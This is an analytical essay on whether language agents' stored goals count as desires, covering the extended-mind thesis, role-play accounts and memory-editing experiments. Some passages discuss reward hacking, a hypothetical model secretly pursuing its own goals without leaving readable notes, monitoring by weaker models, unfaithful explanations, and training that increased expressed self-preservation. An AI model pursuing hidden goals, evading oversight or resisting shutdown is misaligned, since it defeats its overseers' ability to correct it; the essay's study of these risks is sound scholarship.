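Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could know aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. The alien example is persuasive, and it also counts against psychofunctionalism, since aliens might not think as we do. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and this objection is harder to answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might consist in acting through reasoning towards one's basic goals, rather than from habit or compulsion. Isabella's party planning would meet that condition, but many readers will feel that the condition leaves out what "attraction"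 was supposed to add to a disposition to pursue something.

Published replies have focused on wellbeing. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of the main theories of wellbeing don't imply that current systems have it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that welfare requires consciousness, or more precisely sentience. One could agree with Veit and still accept the earlier step, that Isabella wants a party, but deny that the party is good for her.

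### Goals that people can read and correct

If an agent's goals are sentences in a file, people can read and change them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes such agents much safer than other kinds of AI. Their argument requires only that the agents behave as though they had desires.

Proponents of this view compare language agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, which designers reward according to a formula that is hard to write so that it captures what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A language agent could be given the instruction "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model like GPT-4 would not interpret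 flipping a brick as stacking it.

Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal, because training rewards the means along with the end. One system was trained to open chests with keys when there were many chests and few keys. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent would stop once it had enough keys for the chests. Written goals would also make it easier for people to catch dangerous plans early, perhaps by having a less capable AI monitor the files.

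However, correcting a goal can take more than one edit. To cancel Isabella's party, someone would have to find the original intention, the plans and reflections based on it, and perhaps the invitations in other characters' memories. Written goals can also be badly specified. An agent could satisfy "Keep Anna's loans from going overdue" by returning all her books today. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the model's common sense to rule out such readings, which moves part of the problem from the agent's objective to the model that interprets it. The model acquired its common sense in training, and their own examples of failed training include language models that learned to agree with their users and one that explained how to steal without getting caught.

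They illustrate the possible gain in safety with figures from Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the risk that people permanently lose control of artificial general intelligence. The estimate in each row of the table is conditional on the events in the rows above it having happened. Their two revised columns show the estimates if language agents have a large effect and if they have a modest one.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large effect | Modest effect |
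|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The large effect divides the risk by about 200 and the modest one by about five. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate an overall reduction of roughly a factor of ten, but admit that precise probabilities are difficult to assign. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the reduction assumed at each step, and they support these assumptions with arguments but no measurements.

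They also consider the possibility that a future model, "GPT-10", has goals of its own and writes party plans that secretly serve those goals. They give two reasons not to worry much. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would need notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

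The first reason no longer describes many agents. MemGPT's instructions describe the memory system to the model in detail, and Anthropic's memory tool includes a warning to the model that its context may disappear. The second reason is better, but it applies only to schemes that need notes. If training had given a model a preference for one supplier, it could choose that supplier for every party without writing the preference down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest further precautions, such as having an older model grade each plan for danger before the agent can act on it.

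There is also evidence that models sometimes misstate their reasons. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could follow a hint in the prompt to a wrong answer, then justify the answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that agents' prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and report that they could not reproduce the result with GPT-4. But an agent's stored text can fill with other people's opinions, as Isabella's did with her guests' suggestions.

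When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a commenter compared language agents with an earlier scheme by Paul Christiano. Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed demanding defences, and the commenter saw no similar discussion in the paper. Yum argued in a published reply that systems which are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use, so work on alignment may do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini answers that the paper's claim concerned catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. This defends the claim as stated but leaves open whether language agents reduce the total risk, since a criminal could also write his goals in plain English.

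### The model and its store as one mind

The arguments so far treat the stored sentence as a representation of the agent's desire. Another argument starts from the question of where a mind ends. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her, and information counts as a belief because of the role it plays.

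"The Extended Mind" then describes a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto inside the skin but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so the difference between the two men's beliefs lies outside their heads. Smallville is close to a real example of this, because its characters share one set of weights and differ only in their text and surroundings.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the notebook comparison to these systems. The larger system may gain a capacity that the bare model lacks when a program adds storage and extra steps. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for instance, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once they were given explicit steps for reasoning and verification. The comparison may suit agents even better than it suits Otto, because Otto would still be a particular person without his notebook,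 while Anna's library agent without its store is the same model that answers everyone else's questions.

The original argument was about beliefs. Otto's desire to see the exhibition is in his head, and the notebook supplies only the address. Clark and Chalmers apply the argument to desire once, when they suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's "extended desire". But the argument extends fairly easily from belief to desire. Suppose Otto writes "see the exhibition on Friday" and has forgotten it by Thursday night. Inga still wants to see the exhibition while she is asleep. If Otto will reliably go because of his note, the same reasoning implies that he still wants to see it too. Anna's agent is in a similar position between Monday and Friday, when the note about her library book is in the store and no model call is reading it.

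### Four conditions and three kinds of text

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case of belief: he consults it constantly, can get at it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote each entry because he had consciously endorsed it. If he had looked up the address once in a guidebook, they would be much less inclined to say that he had believed it all along. Agents' stored goals have these four features to different degrees.

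| Condition | Persona text in every prompt | Plan retrieved by a ranking formula | Note in a searchable archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | When it outranks other records | Only if the model searches |
| Easy access | Yes | Automatic, but sometimes missed | Depends on the query |
| Automatic trust | Usually, depending on the prompt | Usually, though events can lead to a new plan | Uncertain |
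| Past endorsement | Often not, because a developer wrote it | Yes, in the sense that the model wrote it | Yes, in the same sense |

Constant use means that the agent rarely acts without consulting the text when the text is relevant. A persona block in Letta easily meets this criterion. Isabella's party plan meets it only when the situation brings the plan up, and the archived marathon note in MemGPT meets it least well.

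Clark and Chalmers are fairly generous about access. They say that Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, still believes what she can retrieve, and they become reluctant only if she has to struggle and the results are mixed. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), which applies their thesis to language agents, gives more weight to speed. It treats a store inside the agent's own process, readable in about 100 microseconds, as eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, and a networked store that takes about a thousand times longer as an outside service. Lucy's case suggests that Clark and Chalmers wouldn't draw the line there. The paper also requires that the program's loop be wired to consult the store. This matters more for goals, because the marathon note has no effect if the program never searches for it, however fast the archive is.

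Trusting a stored desire takes more than trusting a stored belief. Otto trusts an address in his notebook by accepting it as true. A model could accept "the user asked for training reminders" as true without treating it as something to do now. For the note to work as a desire, the system also has to adopt the aim, and agents sometimes ignore the aims in their own files.

Ranking the three texts by past endorsement reverses their order. The persona text best meets the conditions of constant use and access, but a developer often wrote it before the agent ran. The archived note meets those conditions least well, yet the model chose to write it. The model also wrote Isabella's detailed plan, although Park and colleagues supplied the intention behind it. If past endorsement is essential, many of the most influential goals in these systems are not the agent's own. Clark and Chalmers call this condition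 arguable because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering. They leave open whether Otto believes an entry that someone else slipped into his notebook.

### Gertler's objections

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler uses a thought experiment to show what can happen if the conditions are too loose. An evil demon controls the thoughts of a woman called Elsa. It is always present, its messages need no decoding, and she can't help accepting them. She also once gave it permission, when she believed it was virtuous. The demon meets all four conditions, but when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she is surely asking about something that isn't part of her mind. The example is realistic for language agents, because anyone with access to an always-loaded file can rewrite what the agent pursues. By the first three conditions, the new goal is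 as much the agent's as the old one. A defender can reply that a brainwashed person really does want what the brainwashers intended, but must then concede that a desire can be the agent's own in this sense even if an intruder put it there.

Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo, who trusts it just as much. If the notebook contains beliefs, the brothers share the same beliefs, which conflicts with the idea that each person has privileged access to his own mind. Two language agents can easily share one file of goals. Few people would insist that a language agent has privileged access to anything, so the conflict is less serious for them, but it is unclear whether there are two desires or one, and whose they are.

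Gertler's most general objection is that the notebook affects Otto's walk only because he reads it and forms a present belief about the address. If Twin Otto misread his own entry as 53rd Street, he would walk to 53rd Street. Similarly, once the scaffold has built the context for an agent's call, changing the file makes no difference to that call. Gertler concludes that only present, active states are strictly part of the mind, and that stored ones count only because they can become active or shape active thought. On that view, Anna's agent has no desire to renew her book until a call reads the note, and Inga, asleep on Thursday night, doesn't strictly want to see the exhibition either. Clark and Chalmers think such a position is extreme, though perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief.

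## The case that stored text only prompts a trained model

Park and colleagues, who built Smallville, never claimed that Isabella wants anything. In a footnote, they compare their agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour is meant to be believable but does not imply "genuine agency". They place their work in a line of research on "believable agents", programs that create an illusion of life by seeming to act of their own volition.

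The comparison with a cartoon character needs some defence, because an animator draws every movement the character makes, while nobody chose in advance that Isabella would ask Maria to help decorate. If a desire of Isabella's didn't produce that request, something else did, and the obvious candidate is the language model. On this view, the store supplies only words about a party, and everything that looks like motivation comes from the model's trained tendency to keep writing a character or follow an instruction. Some critics add that neither tendency would count as wanting a party, since nothing happens to the system if the party fails.

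### Continuing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the hidden text that opens a chatbot conversation and describes the character the chatbot should adopt. A model trained to continue human writing will follow this description with the sort of thing that character would say. People can then talk about what the character wants, as they do with characters in a play, without claiming that the model wants anything.

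In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explains why learning to predict text might give a model this ability. People write documents to achieve their goals, so predicting the next word well often depends on guessing correctly about the writer. He argues that a model can infer and represent properties of the agent that produced a text. A prompt that contains Isabella's plan reads like part of a story about a woman organising a party, and in most such stories the organiser invites people.

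Shanahan and colleagues call the model, together with the procedure that samples words from it, a simulator. They think the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, so no hidden agent is playing Isabella for reasons of its own. This is a problem for using the role-play reading against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Under their marionette test, Isabella lacks desires if another mind's thoughts about her behaviour explain that behaviour. A simulator without beliefs isn't another mind, so she would pass. To show that she fails, a critic has to credit the model with thoughts about what she will do, which Shanahan and colleagues deny it has.

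Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to illustrate how a model differs from a human actor. A human player thinks of an object and answers yes or no about it, while a chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without picking an object at the start, so many objects remain possible until the end. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. The model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, without ever committing to one, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

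They note in a footnote that the chatbot could easily overcome this shortcoming by recording the object in a hidden monologue. For agents with a text store, this footnote matters more than the example itself. Isabella's scaffold similarly records the party, so a reply that draws on the record should put it at five o'clock on the 14th, however often someone regenerates the reply.

Her stored text settles only the choices it covers. If it doesn't settle whether she would cancel the party to sit with a sick friend, ten regenerated answers to that question might well differ. Shanahan and colleagues propose a similar check for false statements. When regenerated, answers that a model makes up vary widely in meaning, while answers based on wrong information in its weights stay much the same. The same method could show how much of a character's objective the stored text fixes and how much the model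 improvises each time.

The role-play argument is weaker for the three systems from 2023, Smallville, MemGPT and Voyager, than for the base models that Shanahan and colleagues wrote about, which have learned only to predict text. All three systems used models that had received further training, and Shanahan and colleagues call the effect of such training on their metaphor "unclear". They also concede that role-play can have real consequences once an agent can send email or use a bank account. A user defrauded by such an agent loses money even if the agent was only playing a role.

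### Following an instruction

A base model has no particular tendency to obey orders. If its prompt contains one, it may continue the text with a refusal, another order or the end of the chapter. The compliance argument starts from the later training that turned such models into assistants.

On this argument, a stored goal is like an order slip in a restaurant kitchen. The cook makes soup because soup is on the slip and his job is to cook what is ordered. If a waiter replaces the slip with one for fish, the cook makes fish. He doesn't need to care whether anyone has soup. Likewise, an agent would have at most one lasting disposition, to follow its prompt, and each stored goal would only supply the details.

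The argument fits some of the behavior of these systems. Whether the marathon note works as an order depends on the fixed prompt around it, and Isabella's readiness to adopt her guests' ideas may come from instruction tuning. Training can also strengthen apparent desires that nobody has written into the stored text. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some training from human feedback made models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation.

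Compliance and role-play predict different behaviour when an order doesn't suit the character. Suppose a researcher writes into a recluse's memory that he is going to hold a Valentine's Day party. A model that stays in character should have him put it off or hold it badly, while one that follows instructions should have him invite the neighbours the next morning. Park and colleagues assigned their party to a woman who enjoys making people feel welcome, so either explanation fits what she did.

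Even if compliance explains the party, Isabella might still have a desire to hold it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin offers one reason to think so, although he doubts that existing language agents have desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne Université course slides, contrasts a 2024 paper of his with *AI Wellbeing*. The slides describe Butlin as thinking that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, so the process of selecting actions must count as succeeding or failing by whether it promotes the agent's objectives. A model that learned to predict the next word meets this condition only if it also learned to respond to a stated goal with outputs that promote it.

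That is close to a definition of following instructions. The compliance argument cites this disposition as evidence against Isabella's desire, but on Butlin's account she would need it, among other things, to have a desire at all. Whether models have acquired it or have only learned to imitate people who pursue goals is an empirical question that research on models' internal workings could help answer. But *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, the abstract of a talk, observes that researchers in this field tend to choose easier questions, such as which computations a model performs.

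### What happens when a goal fails

It is hard to see what the agent loses if Anna's library book goes overdue. Anna pays the fine, while the agent's weights stay the same, the server keeps running and the next call goes ahead as usual.

Animals, by contrast, have to keep themselves alive, and one that ignores its hunger for long enough dies. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Kevin Mitchell said that language models aren't alive, aren't anchored in the world and can't die. He gave these as reasons to doubt that larger models will lead to general intelligence, but they could also be used to deny that models have goals. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also point to the models' lack of a biological body, but they argue that a person and a model together can produce a new form of agency, closer to intentional agency than earlier tools allowed. This fits the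 library errand well, since the agent carries out the steps and Anna has the reason to care.

It is also unclear what an agent would be protecting if it tried to preserve itself. Shanahan and colleagues list several possibilities for a chatbot character under threat: particular servers, the process that serves all current users, the instance talking to one user, or a saved state that someone could restore later. For an animal, the answer is largely its body. An agent's text store may be the closest equivalent, but anyone with access can copy it into two new agents. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, argues that their unstable identity, continuity and consistency put their agency in doubt.

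But survival can't be the only thing that makes a goal important. A novelist may want people to read her last book after she dies. If nobody does, her wish goes unfulfilled, even though that can no longer affect her.

When a system learns from reward, failure changes the system, even if it isn't alive. An unsuccessful action brings less reward, which makes the system less likely to act that way again. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2024) notes an apparent connection between this kind of learning and agency. AI researchers standardly call such systems agents, and the mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience is that people and other animals also learn this way.

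In his paper on language agents, as the Sorbonne slides describe it, Butlin asks whether a system is sensitive to "instrumental value". A sensitive system uses information about its goals to change itself, so that its later outputs serve those goals better over several steps. A program that has only learned to label images doesn't do this. Butlin thinks Smallville's characters do, because memory and reflection let them learn which actions are useful. He is more confident about agents that use Reflexion. By this test, a change in stored text can serve the same function as a change in weights. Voyager's log of failed tasks would have a similar effect whenever it leads the model to propose a more achievable task.

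Butlin, however, thinks that being an agent isn't enough to have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a mental state that makes him turn on radios. Radioman sees no value in having the radios on, and the state has no connection to his other concerns. Intuitively, he has no reason to turn on the next radio. Butlin concludes that a desire must do more than combine with beliefs to produce action.

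He therefore adds the condition that the way an agent acquires and changes its desires should tend to make them fit together. In people, frustration can lead someone to give up one of two conflicting aims, and reflection can lead them to endorse or repress an aim. A shared source of reward can also connect different desires. Shea similarly argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent.

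According to the slides, Smallville's characters fail this condition because designers fixed their goals and reflection operates on memories, not on goals. Goals and memories are less separate than this suggests, since the scaffold stores both in one list and Isabella's interests did change, but the objection still has force. If nobody had come to her party, the scaffold would have recorded an empty café and rated the record's importance. Reflection might later have produced a lesson from that record, but Park and colleagues describe no component that checks whether a goal has succeeded and revises the others accordingly.

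One can also doubt that every desire needs such a history. A man with a sudden craving for liquorice may have no idea where it came from, and it may conflict with his diet, but we would still say he wants some. Butlin's condition may describe how human desires typically develop without being necessary for each one.

Bradley (2025) criticises a different part of the argument in *AI Wellbeing*. *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the mental states that matter for wellbeing.

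Veit thinks welfare requires sentience, and he compares agents that lack it with plants. A plant can be more or less healthy, and its owner may love it, but he thinks neither fact gives it welfare. He also considers someone who discovers that he has been unconsciously working towards something that doesn't attract him. Veit thinks success wouldn't make this person's life better, because the desire is alien to him. *AI Wellbeing* holds the opposite view, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that others also think the satisfaction and frustration of desires matter in beings without consciousness.

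### An agent with hunger and thirst

In *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an agent something closer to needs. Their system, D2A, plays a woman named Alice who lives in a four-room house described in text. The scaffold stores eleven values for her, each from 0 to 10. Six concern her body: satiety, hydration, wakefulness, cleanliness, comfort and health. The other five are safety, social connection, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction.

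Each value has a target that depends on Alice's personality. For social connection, the target is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if she is slightly sociable. The researchers measure her total dissatisfaction at step t by adding up the shortfalls:

δₜ = Σ max(v* − vₜ, 0)

The sum runs over all the needs, where v* is a need's target and vₜ is its current value. If Alice's social connection is 6, it adds 3 to the total when she is extremely sociable and 1 when she is slightly sociable. Values above their targets add nothing, so a surplus of comfort can't make up for hunger.

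At each step, the system runs through the following procedure:

1. The scaffold lowers each value by 1 with a probability that depends on Alice's personality.
2. The model turns the values into sentences. In the paper's example, a satiety of 2 becomes a description of someone nearly starved and too weak to concentrate.
3. The model proposes three activities, imagines how Alice would feel after each and selects one.
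4. An environment controller, which uses the same language model, describes the result. Alice might find ingredients in the fridge, cook a meal and eat it.
5. The scaffold asks the model for new values. After the meal, satiety rises from 2 to 8.

The researchers compared D2A with three other agents that received goals, personality profiles or habits but not the current state of Alice's needs. GPT-4o judged which of two activity sequences looked more human. D2A won 85 per cent of its comparisons with ReAct, 72 per cent with LLMob, which plans from the character's profile, and 66 per cent with BabyAGI, which maintains a ranked task list. The chart's caption appears to swap the winners and losers, but the text makes clear that D2A won. Each percentage comes from 100 pairings of only 15 sequences per agent, so it is less precise than it looks. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that human judges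 largely agreed with GPT-4o.

D2A also reduced dissatisfaction more than the other agents over eight steps from random starting values. This is unsurprising, since only D2A received information about the needs that the measure tracks. When every need started at 5, its advantage over 12 steps was much smaller. Three people who simulated a morning routine in the same house did best. The paper describes their instructions inconsistently, once as including the desire values and once as only a description of the house. If they saw only that description, they met Alice's needs better than D2A without knowing what those needs were.

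D2A's values fall whatever the model does, so unlike Isabella's store, they keep giving the agent reasons to start new activities without a person assigning new tasks. But the values influence the model only through its prompt. When the researchers removed the step that turns the numbers into sentences, D2A satisfied its needs more slowly. The model seems to have responded more readily to a description of hunger than to a low number.

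The prompts also ask the model which action would best satisfy its immediate desires, so the instruction may supply much of the motivation. One could test this by keeping the values and descriptions but asking the model to choose the action that leaves Alice worst off. If the model then starves her, the low satiety value did not motivate eating by itself. If she still goes to the fridge, it is probably because the model has learned from human writing what hungry people do.

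Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agent a plan for the next few hours. Over 42 steps, the agent with a plan met its needs slightly less well, though they don't report how much results varied between runs. They suggest that it tended to stick to the plan when its needs changed. A person might also skip lunch to keep to a timetable, but hunger would eventually affect her concentration. In D2A, a satiety of 0 puts a more alarming sentence in the prompt but doesn't change the model's abilities.

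A designer could connect the values to something the agent depends on, for example by allowing fewer model calls when satiety is low. Failing to eat would then make the agent worse at everything it does. As built, D2A adds a changing input and an instruction to respond to it, which counts as motivation only under a theory that requires nothing more.

### Human desires need machinery too

Hunger signals from the body are also inputs to the human brain. They lead a person to eat only because the brain responds to them in the right way, yet hungry people still want food. Isabella's plan could therefore still be a desire even though it does nothing without a trained model. To show that it isn't, a critic has to identify a relevant difference between the model and the human brain, as Butlin tries to do.

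The whole agent may also have capacities that the model lacks. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) concludes that language models aren't agents yet, but that combining Smallville's architecture with modules from a system called Coscientist might produce one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments against attributing minds to language models. It recommends more caution in attributing consciousness than in attributing beliefs and desires, which it treats as less demanding to attribute.

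One difference between people and these agents favours the critics. The same fixed weights can serve a character who wants a party and another who wants to prevent one, and someone can switch the character from one aim to the other by editing the right sentences. Editing a hungry person's diary will not stop her wanting lunch. Many human aims are easier to change, however. A person who learns that the café has closed may drop her plan for a party at once, but she still wanted the party before she heard the news.

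If the role-play or compliance argument is right, the sufficiency claim is false, because stored text then produces goal-directed behaviour only through dispositions that training put into the weights. Neither argument refutes the persistence claim. Even if the note about Anna's book is only a prompt, deleting every copy should end the errand, although the general helpfulness that would have led the model to act on the note would remain in the weights.

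## Does the stored text direct what the agent does?

Editing Isabella's party plan should change what she pursues whether the plan is her desire or, as the rival view holds, the model is continuing a character or following an instruction. Deleting or editing stored text therefore shows whether it affects the agent's behavior, but not which view is right. Giving the same text to a differently trained model is more revealing. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, but mostly on memories of past tasks and seldom on stored objectives.

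### Agents copy their own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that save finished tasks with their solutions and, when given a new task, retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored solution, which the paper calls "experience-following".

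Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied. An intervention on the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately. In another test, they added random errors to the starting records, and performance fell rapidly within 500 cases.

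The rule for adding records to the store made a large difference over long runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the scaffold adds to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

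With the same model weights, the agent scored 13 or 39 per cent on the hospital questions, depending on which of its own answers were stored. It used stored wrong answers as examples for later tasks, and the mistakes it copied were then stored too. When the scaffold deleted rarely used records and those that had led to poor results, the agent's accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.9 per cent, with 248 records in the store instead of 1,012. But deletion helped only when the results were checked accurately. When a language model did the checking, deleting records that seemed unhelpful lowered attack detection from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

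*mini-psych-agent* (2026) reports a related tendency in three other models that took part in psychological experiments. Memory helped them use past outcomes as people do, but also made them repeat earlier decisions more often than people do.

### Concrete records count for more than lessons

Smallville's scaffold stores both observations and reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from those observations. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that general conclusions guided agents less than records of the events behind them. They tested four agent designs that learn from stored experience, using models from several companies. Three keep both step-by-step records of earlier tasks and short lessons drawn from them, while the fourth keeps only lessons.

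The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks, such as that art expresses human creativity. Then they measured how often the agent succeeded. The results below come from one design on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

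| Model | Change to the store | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Unrelated records replace the curated examples | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | The agent's own records are empty | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Symbols replace the lessons | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | The steps in the agent's own records are out of order | 75.4% | 47.0% |

The agent completed one fewer task out of 134 when symbols replaced every lesson. In the design that stores only lessons, tested on web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant or meaningless text worked about as well as keeping them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

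The store also matters less when the model's weights already contain what the task needs. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 62 of 100 questions from a general-knowledge test with its store intact, and 63 to 65 when the store was altered, depending on the alteration.

However, these experiments measured success, and an agent's behaviour can change without changing how often it succeeds. In one of the failures that Zhao and colleagues print, a lesson directed the agent's behaviour quite specifically. A user asked how much refund to expect from a cancelled order. The agent had retrieved a lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so it didn't open them and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the details of the right order and correctly reported $365.42. If lessons help about as often as they harm, the average success rate will show neither effect.

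The irrelevant lessons also gave the agent nothing to pursue. A remark about art is unlikely to divert it from finding a refund, but a memory that expresses a preference might. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) compared irrelevant memories with memories that express preferences in a test of which news outlets agents cite. Across six models, an irrelevant memory about a houseplant produced no detectable change on any of five measures. Memories about preferred outlets, Republican identity or distrust of the media changed the citations, and three of the shifts relative to the houseplant memory were between 35 and 37 points. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) also indicates that misleading memories can divert an agent from its task.

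### Reminders at the right moment

An agent can have a requirement in its context and still violate it. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but a database lookup showed that he was a regular member. The agent later paid compensation based on his claim, even though the lookup was part of the conversation. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "behavioral state decay", meaning that information that should affect the next action no longer does.

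A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the task and the last eight messages at every step. It updates a bank of facts and past attempts, then either writes a short reminder for the acting model or outputs nothing. In the airline case, the reminder was to rely on the verified records. The acting model's weights and basic instructions stayed the same.

| Test | Acting model | Success alone | Success with reminders |
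|---|---|---|---|
| 85 command-line tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| 85 command-line tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| 278 customer-service conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| 278 customer-service conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gains for Opus are small, just two command-line tasks and seven conversations. Sonnet's gains are larger, but its helper was also a stronger model. Wu and colleagues varied the help Sonnet received in the customer-service test to find out what produced its gains.

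| What Sonnet 4.5 receives | Success |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 58.6% |
| Records that an ordinary memory system retrieves | 60.8% |
| Advice from Opus, which has no memory bank | 60.8% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| A reminder only when Opus outputs one (61.8% in the main results) | 61.2% |

Sonnet did better with selected reminders than with the whole bank, which fits the idea that having the right text in context isn't enough. The difference is only about seven conversations, though, and each ran once. Advice from Opus without a bank did almost as well as the full system, so much of the improvement may come from a second model reading the current situation rather than from the stored text. But the full system had the most even results across airline, retail and telephone customers, whereas Opus's advice without a bank lowered success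 with airline customers from 68 to 62 per cent.

The helper's training also mattered. With an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the helper, an agent's average reward on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. It rose to 0.734 after the researchers trained the helper to manage the bank and time its reminders.

An agent may almost never act on a stored intention when nothing in the situation prompts it to. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) tested three models with an ordinary memory system. On tasks that required remembering to act later, they scored 0, 1.3 and 0 per cent. Qwen3-14B, one of the two models that scored 0, scored 100 per cent on tasks that called for a response to a trigger. Anna's agent might therefore reliably renew her book if a message mentioned it on Friday, but never renew it without such a prompt.

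### Giving one model's memory to another

All these experiments change the text that a model receives. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed the model partway through a series of linked tasks, such as buying several products that had to work together within a budget. The new model took over with the old one's full history in its context, and the researchers measured whether it adopted the old model's habits. For a habit such as the length of search queries, they calculated

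π = (v₍X→Y₎ − v₍Y₎) / (v₍X₎ − v₍Y₎)

where v₍X₎ and v₍Y₎ are the averages for models X and Y when each works from its own history, and v₍X→Y₎ is the average for Y when it works from X's. Suppose X normally writes queries of ten words and Y of four (invented figures). If Y writes eight-word queries after inheriting X's history, π is 4/6, or about 0.67, so Y has moved two-thirds of the way towards X.

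Such shifts occurred in both directions. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions its budget and checks its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the text of the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model.

The effect of summarizing a history on performance depended on which model had produced it. Over three kinds of task, the small model completed 28.6 per cent with the large model's full history but only 14.7 per cent with a summary of it. The large model completed 23.7 per cent with the small model's full history and 29.9 per cent with a summary. Summaries weakened the transfer of habits, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that concrete records have more influence than lessons. A model given another agent's history can also pick up that agent's departures from its goal, which is the subject of *Inherited Goal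 Drift* (2026).

A store can also transfer useful knowledge, but only what its text contains. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote on robot-control tasks more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but low-level control habits that the notes didn't mention did not transfer. *MemCollab* (2026) found that a memory built by one model can help a second model less than a memory built from the second model's own work.

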